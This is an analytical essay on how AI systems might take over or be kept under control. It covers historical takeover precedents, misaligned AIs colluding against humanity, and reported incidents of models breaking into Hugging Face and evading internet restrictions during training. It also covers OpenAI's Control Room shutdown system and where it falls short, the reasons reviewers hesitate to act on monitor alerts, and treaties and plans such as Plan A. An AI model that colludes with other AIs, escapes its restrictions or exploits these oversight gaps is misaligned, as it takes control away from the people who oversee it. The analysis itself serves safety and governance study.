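Daniel Kokotajlo argued in his 2020 essay *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* that a small group can take over a much larger society with only a moderate advantage. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell in 1521. Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he captured the Inca emperor in 1532. Kokotajlo thought an AI with somewhat better technology and strategy might similarly prevail while it still had only a small share of the world's resources.

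The Spaniards had a lot of help. Tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and other enemies of the Aztecs fought alongside Cortés. In June 1520 the Aztecs drove him out of their capital and killed hundreds of his men. Smallpox struck the city a few months later, killing the new emperor and many who would have defended it. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed the previous emperor, and his sons had just fought a civil war over the succession.

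Kokotajlo's third example, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, had no advantage from disease, because people around the Indian Ocean had long lived with the same diseases as Europeans. With a modest lead and a few thousand men at most, he still captured Goa, Malacca and Hormuz, three of the region's most important ports. But that lead did not extend Portuguese control much beyond ports and sea routes, and the large states inland remained independent.

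These cases suggest that the lead an AI needs depends heavily on how divided its opponents are. The Tlaxcalans joined Cortés to defeat an enemy and ended up under Spanish rule. A government that relied on a misaligned AI to defeat a rival country could make the same mistake. The analogy is weaker for a race between AI companies. The Aztecs couldn't have built ocean-going ships or bred enough horses for an army in two years, whereas a company that falls behind in AI often already has the researchers, chips and methods it needs to catch up.

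The American nuclear monopoly is a better example of a lead over a capable rival. The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. During those four years the Soviet Union tightened its control of Eastern Europe, and in 1948 it blockaded West Berlin. The monopoly didn't give the United States control of the world or even stop its main rival from challenging it.

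One reason is that the bomb gave the United States an advantage in only one kind of weapon, and it had few of them, about nine in mid-1946 and 13 a year later. The Soviet Union had an enormous army in Europe. Using the bomb to prevent a Soviet one would have meant starting another major war soon after World War II, and American leaders didn't know how little time they had. In 1948 the CIA thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953.

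A superintelligence might lead in many fields at once, including in estimating how long its lead would last. It might also be more willing to use its lead than the United States was during its nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949. But that monopoly shows that even a lead of several years can be too short if its holder can't produce enough weapons or won't accept the consequences of using them. Today's leads in AI last only months, so they would have to produce a much greater advantage, much more quickly, to be decisive.

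### Deterrence by sabotage

Rival countries might also try to stop a leader from getting further ahead. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that if one state tried to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, because they would be at that state's mercy if it succeeded and in danger from the AI if it lost control. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

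Sabotage could begin quietly, with spies or hackers degrading a training run, and escalate to open cyberattacks on power stations and datacentres. As a last resort, a state could bomb the datacentres. The three argued that this threat already exists because datacentres are large and vulnerable. They also argued that governments could make it more stable, for example by stating clearly which projects would provoke an attack and by building datacentres away from cities.

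Critics doubt that the comparison with nuclear weapons holds. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but there may be no clear moment at which an AI project becomes intolerable. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold calls this an "observability problem". A state might fail to notice a rival's breakthrough, or attack because it wrongly believed there had been one. Its intelligence service would presumably know less than METR's researchers, who had 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's data and still couldn't say whether progress had sped up by 30 percent or tripled.

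The threat also becomes less effective once a project succeeds. Destroying a datacentre can stop a training run, but a finished model can be copied to another site in minutes. A state would therefore have to strike early, when the evidence was weakest. If the leading state had nuclear weapons, bombing its datacentres could start the war that deterrence is meant to prevent.

Defenders of the idea can reply that a state doesn't need proof to make a threat, and that a leading country might be more careful if it were unsure what its rivals would tolerate. Even if sabotage slowed that country by only a few months, a close rival could catch up. Sabotage would do less to protect people from systems that both countries had already deployed, as in *AI 2027*, where each country's leaders trust the AI that is working against them.

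A government might also slow down out of self-interest. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that can race towards superintelligence or pause. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe for both. The result depends partly on how far ahead one state is and how much it would gain by winning.

A simplified calculation shows how this works. Give a safe victory a value of 1 and suppose the loser gets nothing. If two equally capable states both pause, each has an even chance of eventually winning, worth 0.5. If one secretly races and is certain to come first unless there is a catastrophe, its expected value is

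0.85 − 0.15C,

where C is the cost of a catastrophe. Racing is then worthwhile if C is less than about 2.3. If the loser would still get 0.3, because it shared some of the benefits, pausing is worth 0.65 and racing makes sense only if C is less than about 1.3. States that expect to live tolerably under a rival's lead therefore have less reason to gamble.

Roussel and colleagues find that two states are most strongly drawn to race when they are nearly level. A clear leader may be willing to pause, but its rival may then race in the hope of overtaking it. A close contest may therefore not keep everyone safe. Rivals of similar strength can stop any one of them from dominating, but they also have the strongest incentive to build systems that none of them can control.

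### Whom the rival AIs would join

Several companies might build superintelligence at about the same time, and all the systems might be misaligned. In the discussion that Kokotajlo began about Buterin's essay, Lukas Finnveden thought such systems would probably be willing and able to cooperate against humanity and "divide the spoils". They could make this deal even if they wanted completely different things, because each could use its share as it liked.

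A commenter called GideonF replied that one of the AIs might do better by siding with people. If three AIs defeated humanity and split everything equally, each would get a third. Humans could offer one of them 80 percent of future resources for help against the other two. If both offers were reliable, the AI should side with humans unless that alliance was less than about 42 percent as likely to succeed as the alliance of AIs (0.333/0.8 ≈ 0.42).

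Thane Ruthenis, another participant, thought people couldn't make a real deal of this kind with a superintelligence because they would have no way to enforce it. The AI could accept their help and turn on them once it had won. If people asked it for tools to verify its promises, he expected it to supply ones that didn't work. Even a mathematical proof wouldn't be safe, since the AI could exploit a bug in the program that checked it or lead people to misunderstand what it proved.

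This is a strong objection to a deal that depends on the AI being generous later, but it is weaker if people get what they need at once. For example, one AI might tell investigators where a rival's hidden copies are, and they could check the machines themselves. They would still have to worry about why it was helping, but the evidence could be useful whatever the AI's motives. Another participant suggested that if companies had their AIs do research together, one that cared about people might warn them about the others.

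People, too, have trouble making credible promises. Finnveden accepted that an alliance among the AIs wasn't certain, but he doubted that humanity would credibly offer an AI such a large part of the future. It is hard to see who could make the offer, since a president couldn't bind other countries or even the next president. An AI that expected people to break their promises might prefer a smaller share from another AI.

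The AIs would also have to trust one another, though they might find this easier. If they could inspect each other's workings, or jointly build a successor that served them all, they wouldn't need to rely on promises. But an AI that could hide its goals from its developers might also hide them from a rival. Under the deals discussed so far, an AI that can win alone has no reason to stay loyal unless the parties have made betrayal impossible.

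Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's models is a modest example of people using one developer's AI against another's. GLM-5.2 scores 152 on Epoch's index, nine points below GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models responsible, which is a lag of nearly eight months at the usual rate of progress. It was still good enough to reconstruct the attack, though not to prevent it. The case shows that a weaker AI can be useful when it does what its users ask, but not what a system with its own goals would do.

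### Why the two sides might fight anyway

Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, examines conflict between AI and people in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* He focuses on AI of broadly human ability and borrows a theory that political scientists use to explain wars between states. Fighting harms both sides, so there is usually a deal that both would prefer to war.

Suppose an AI and humanity are contesting resources worth 100. The AI has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. The AI can expect 50 from fighting (60 − 10) and humanity can expect 30 (40 − 10). Both would be better off with any peaceful division that gave the AI between 50 and 70.

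Goldstein argues that two familiar obstacles to such agreements would be especially serious here. One is poor information. People find it hard to measure what an AI can do or understand what it is thinking, so they might believe they had a 70 percent chance of winning when they really had 40. They would then expect 60 from a war and refuse to let the AI have more than 40, while the AI would insist on at least 50.

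The other obstacle is that both sides may be unable to promise to keep the agreement as their relative power changes. Suppose the AI's chance of winning will rise to 90 percent within a year as it improves. It will then expect 80 from a war and demand at least that much, leaving humanity with 20 or less. People who foresee this might fight now, when they can expect 30, unless the AI can guarantee that it won't use its future strength to renegotiate. An intelligence explosion would make such shifts larger and faster than any between modern states.

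Goldstein's remedies address these causes. Better measurements of AI ability would reduce the risk that one side misjudges the other, and limits on how fast AI improves would make sudden shifts in power less likely. He also suggests giving AI systems a place in democratic institutions, so that they could pursue their interests without fighting. That would make sense for systems that people could still outvote or restrain, but it would do little to constrain a superintelligence that could overrule those institutions.

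The same problem arises between AIs, and it explains why the two misaligned AIs in Steven Veld's 2026 AI Futures Project scenario about competing companies gamble on war before the aligned Elara-3 overtakes them. A settlement would have to protect them after Elara-3 became much stronger, and they would have to trust that protection.

Both possible alliances form in Veld's scenario. The misaligned AIs work together, while Elara-3 works with people because it is aligned, not because they offered it a better deal. If Elara-3 had also been misaligned, the close race would have given people a third AI to bargain with, but little to offer it that it couldn't hope to take.

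## Handing over control and taking it back

Bargaining with AI matters most to people who can no longer give it orders. In *AI 2027*, people give up that ability as Agent-5 earns the trust of one office after another. The Deployment premise therefore has to include loss of control as well as widespread use, because people can use a system everywhere and still be able to stop.

| Level of handover | Who decides | What it would take to withdraw the AI |
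|---|---|---|
| Use | A person who can check the AI's work | Doing the job another way |
| Reliance | A person who can't do or check the job nearly as well without the AI | Accepting slower or worse results, perhaps for years |
| Delegated authority | The AI, within limits a person has set | Revoking its permission |
| Irreversible control | The AI | Nothing that people can still do |

Reliance and delegated authority can exist separately. Someone who lets an agent order groceries has delegated a decision but could easily go shopping instead. The officials in *AI 2027* who consult Agent-5 for hours a day still sign the orders themselves, but they can't manage without it. The combination is the most dangerous, because people who depend on an AI may be unwilling to revoke its authority even when they could do so immediately.

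### How far people have gone

AI companies have handed over the most control, and AI now writes most of the code at the leading ones. On November 30, 2026, the heads of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a letter to the prime minister with figures from two of them. Inc. Russia reported that in August Claude models did most of the work on 26 percent of Anthropic's research tasks, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The average OpenAI researcher directed nearly six eight-hour workdays of agent work each day, up from about half a workday at the start of the year. These figures are largely the companies' own estimates. Anthropic had not yet seen AI develop a new model entirely by itself.

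Someone who directs six days' work in one day can't read all of it. AISI warned that once AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AIs to check the work. Any mistakes those AIs miss could then affect the next generation of models. People can lose oversight this way by running out of time, without anyone deciding to give it up.

Ordinary users have begun to delegate too. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and buy things through the accounts a user connects. OpenAI launched them for its more expensive subscriptions in September 2026 and opened them to people paying $20 a month in December. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with Meta's rival agent, Muse, in a month and a half. Users can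 easily withdraw this authority by disconnecting their accounts, but they can't undo some of what an agent has already done, such as sending an email.

Governments mostly seem to be at the first two levels. In December 2025 the Pentagon announced a website, GenAI.mil, that offered Google's Gemini to its roughly 3 million military and civilian staff for tasks such as drafting and summarising documents. Albania went further, at least in name, in September 2025, when its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister and said it would take over decisions on public contracts. The official decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so a person still held the legal authority.

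Military pressure could lead governments to hand over much more control. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race would speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis, when they might also trust an AI's judgement too much. They point to the Soviet "dead hand", a system meant to allow nuclear retaliation even if an attack had killed the country's leaders. A weaker state that feared a surprise attack might want a similar system run by AI. It would deliberately give up the chance to change its mind, because an enemy that could stop the retaliation would have less reason to fear it.

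### How OpenAI stops its models

None of these examples amounts to irreversible control, and OpenAI has twice shown that a company can halt its most advanced work. In August 2026, after its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its newest models for two weeks. It also said that staff are supposed to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert from its monitoring system is a false alarm.

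That procedure went wrong in September. A model in training found a gap in the restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run didn't stop automatically as it should have. Staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes the company as saying the failure had led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped".

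OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, OpenAI cut the models off from the internet before training resumed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that teams of its strongest models now constantly try to break out so that staff can find weaknesses in the barriers.

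In November the company introduced a central off switch. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that the system tracks every research job in which a model produces output, and can halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It works as follows:

1. Each job receives an identification number when it starts.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model asks Control Room whether the job may continue.
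3. If a person or an automatic monitor has stopped the job, Control Room refuses.
4. If Control Room itself fails, every request is refused until it is working again.

The model can't keep running by ignoring a shutdown instruction, because the check happens outside the job it is working on. The shorter delay would matter a great deal with faster AI. A model that thought at 50 times human speed would do about 125 hours' worth of human thinking in two and a half hours, but only about half an hour's worth in 35 seconds.

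However, the 35 seconds start only once someone has decided to stop the job, and in September people were unsure whether they should. Control Room also covers only research, though Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI has separate systems for taking down released models. Neither Control Room nor those systems could stop a stolen or escaped copy on somebody else's computers, because it could run there without OpenAI's permission.

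An off switch is also useless against behaviour that nobody notices. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. So even if OpenAI gets better at stopping its models, people may get worse at telling when to stop them.

### Why people might not use the switch

Reviewers will have reason to doubt even a good monitor's alerts, because real attempts to do harm are rare. Suppose a monitor watches 100,000 jobs, 10 of which involve serious misbehaviour. It catches 9 of the 10 but also raises a false alarm on one harmless job in every 1,000, or about 100 in all. Only about 8 percent of its alerts (9 of 109) are then real, and a reviewer who has seen about 11 false alarms for each real one will be inclined to wait for more evidence.

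A company can deal with this by stopping the job first and investigating afterwards, since 100 needless interruptions would do little harm to its research. The same policy would be much harder to apply to all the AI in a company or a country. Stopping everything would be so disruptive that the people in charge would want strong evidence first, and a capable misaligned AI would try to keep them from getting it.

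Competition makes it even harder for a company to stop. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers, and that Anthropic said it didn't need to slow down. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports OpenAI's complaint that its pause had put it at a disadvantage, and that it had to decide without knowing whether other companies applied comparable standards. Anthropic later delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks, but said this had nothing to do with any safety incident.

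OpenAI paused anyway, which is evidence that a leading company will accept some losses. But the pauses lasted days or weeks and mostly affected models not in use outside the company. Stopping deployed systems would be harder. A company that delays a training run loses money and perhaps its lead, but a hospital or power grid that depended on AI might not be able to run safely for eleven days without it. People could reduce this danger by keeping older systems and trained staff in reserve, but competition also gives them a reason to save that money.

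In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano argues that "just shut it down" is harder than it sounds. He therefore thinks companies should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to brake when it counts. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on the committee that oversees OpenAI's safety work. Speaking for himself, he puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can.

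### Promises, bills and laws

Most commitments to keep people in charge aren't binding. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Voice of America noted that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement Bessent described. Even a written version would have to define "involved", because an officer who approved 100 targets an hour would have 36 seconds for each.

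In an earlier and narrower understanding, Xi and President Biden affirmed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This was also a political statement, with no inspections or penalties. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to such a limit.

The presidents of China and the United States agreed in May to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), from CISS at Tsinghua University. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) recommends a modest approach he calls "AI safety in parallel". Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems. He plans to make this a priority when Britain leads the G20 in 2027,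 according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which was still a discussion draft. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a more drastic bill in September. Common Dreams reports that it would ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules were in place, and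 create a Cabinet-level agency to oversee AI. None of the four proposals is law.

They also mainly cover which models companies may build or release. A regulator could keep every dangerous model off the market and still leave a ministry free to give an approved one too much authority.

Some rules are binding. Fortune (2026) reports that the EU AI Act requires developers of frontier models to adopt a safety policy. In its policy, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" of a model that reaches its highest level of risk until suitable safeguards exist, but the company chose to make that promise and decides whether a model has reached that level. The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's rules on weapons required designers to leave commanders "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". These rules bound the armed forces, but they didn't require a person to approve each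 shot, and the Pentagon could rewrite them without asking Congress.

### Plan A

*AI 2040*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*, proposes a much stronger agreement. The project calls the strategy "Plan A" and describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains the plan in *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten.

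The plan begins with an agreement between the United States and China in the late 2020s. China has a reason to accept because it is losing the race and would be better off with an enforced tie. Neither country has to trust the other. They jointly control the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones and move them to datacentres that both sides can inspect. The project estimates that the two countries could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that the technology for monitoring the datacentres would take one or two years to prepare.

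Companies keep developing AI, but only up to a ceiling that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop at about the level of the best human experts. Because they don't yet assume these AIs are safe, they keep them in guarded datacentres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries watch everything these AIs do. Billions of copies work on alignment under these conditions.

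In the scenario, once people are confident they have solved the problem, around 2040, they give the AIs what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government. The AIs have the final say over nuclear weapons and can stop a coup. People keep the "policy layer" of day-to-day decisions. An intelligence explosion follows soon afterwards, but the AIs could wait much longer if they thought it necessary.

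Until then, Plan A is meant to keep the arrangement reversible. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview from July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo explains that computing power would keep growing during the agreement, so if the agreement collapsed, the new race would be even faster than the old one. For this reason, each country would be able to destroy the other's new datacentres, which would either have built-in kill switches or stand in a third country. America might build in Mongolia, for example, and China in Canada, so that an attack on the datacentres would be less likely to start a war.

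Plan A estimates a 5 to 20 percent chance that governments will adopt it or something like it. Even if they do, Kokotajlo thinks there would be roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe. He recommends the plan because he considers the alternatives worse.

MIRI's researchers would stop earlier. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict large training runs and dangerous research until AI development can continue safely. People could keep using today's AI. Kokotajlo is sympathetic, partly because a halt would avoid the enormous social changes in Plan A, but he worries that it would have to last too long. A new president might abandon it before anyone had solved alignment. Alexander cites New START, the last treaty limiting American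 and Russian nuclear weapons, as a precedent; it expired in 2026. He adds that a secret project using the missing 1.5 percent of chips might achieve a decisive advantage after somewhat more than a decade.

### Would people still have a choice?

Some readers doubt that people could live with millions of expert-level AIs for several years and still decide for themselves whether to hand over power. According to Kokotajlo, MIRI's researchers expect failure even sooner, when officials approve AIs that only seem aligned. Kokotajlo answers that AIs from many companies would monitor one another, while other AIs constantly tried to defeat the monitoring so that people could improve it. He also stresses that Plan A sets no deadline, so the countries could extend the pause if nobody had solved alignment by 2040.

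People could refuse to hand over more control, but taking back what they had already given up would be much harder. In the scenario, only 8 percent of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37, and most people's income depends on what AIs produce. A government that discovered a serious fault in every leading model would have to choose between tolerating it and shutting down most of the economy. Relying on AIs could limit people's choices years before they formally gave the AIs any authority. Plan A's main protection is that the models come from different developers, so one fault is less likely to affect them all. But Plan A also calls for companies to publish their training methods, which could make the models more alike.

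Leading figures in the AI industry have argued against handing over control. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". InfoCom reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman think even a perfectly aligned system could slip out of human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. They propose limits on how far superintelligence may surpass humans, which society could raise as safety methods improve. They haven't settled who would enforce these limits, which would be based partly on how well a model predicts text. That measure is hard to compare between companies and misses some kinds of improvement.

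Alexander replies that people are dangerous too. As long as they control nuclear weapons, a leader can start a war or use the armed forces to seize power, and each year of delay adds to that risk. Suppose that keeping the weapons under human control carries a 1 percent chance of catastrophe a year, while handing them over now carries a one-time 15 percent chance because the AIs might be misaligned. If another year of research would reduce the 15 percent to 10, people should wait. Once a further year would reduce it by less than one percentage point, waiting adds more risk than it removes.

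This reasoning depends on an estimate of how likely the AIs are to be misaligned, and a misaligned AI would try to distort that estimate. Kokotajlo himself warns that some failures may become apparent only when it is too late to correct them. He hopes researchers will eventually be able to prove that an AI is aligned, but says there may be no way to do so.

If the plan worked, AIs would still end up with decisive power, because people had chosen to give it to them. A president who changed his mind about the handover could get the missiles back only if the AIs' goals led them to obey him. Those goals might be the ones people wanted in 2040, but later generations would have to live with them too.

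Someone would also have to interpret the division between sovereignty and policy, for example by deciding whether a president's order for a naval blockade was ordinary foreign policy or the first step towards a nuclear war. People could write rules for such cases in advance, but the AIs would control the weapons in any dispute over what the rules meant.
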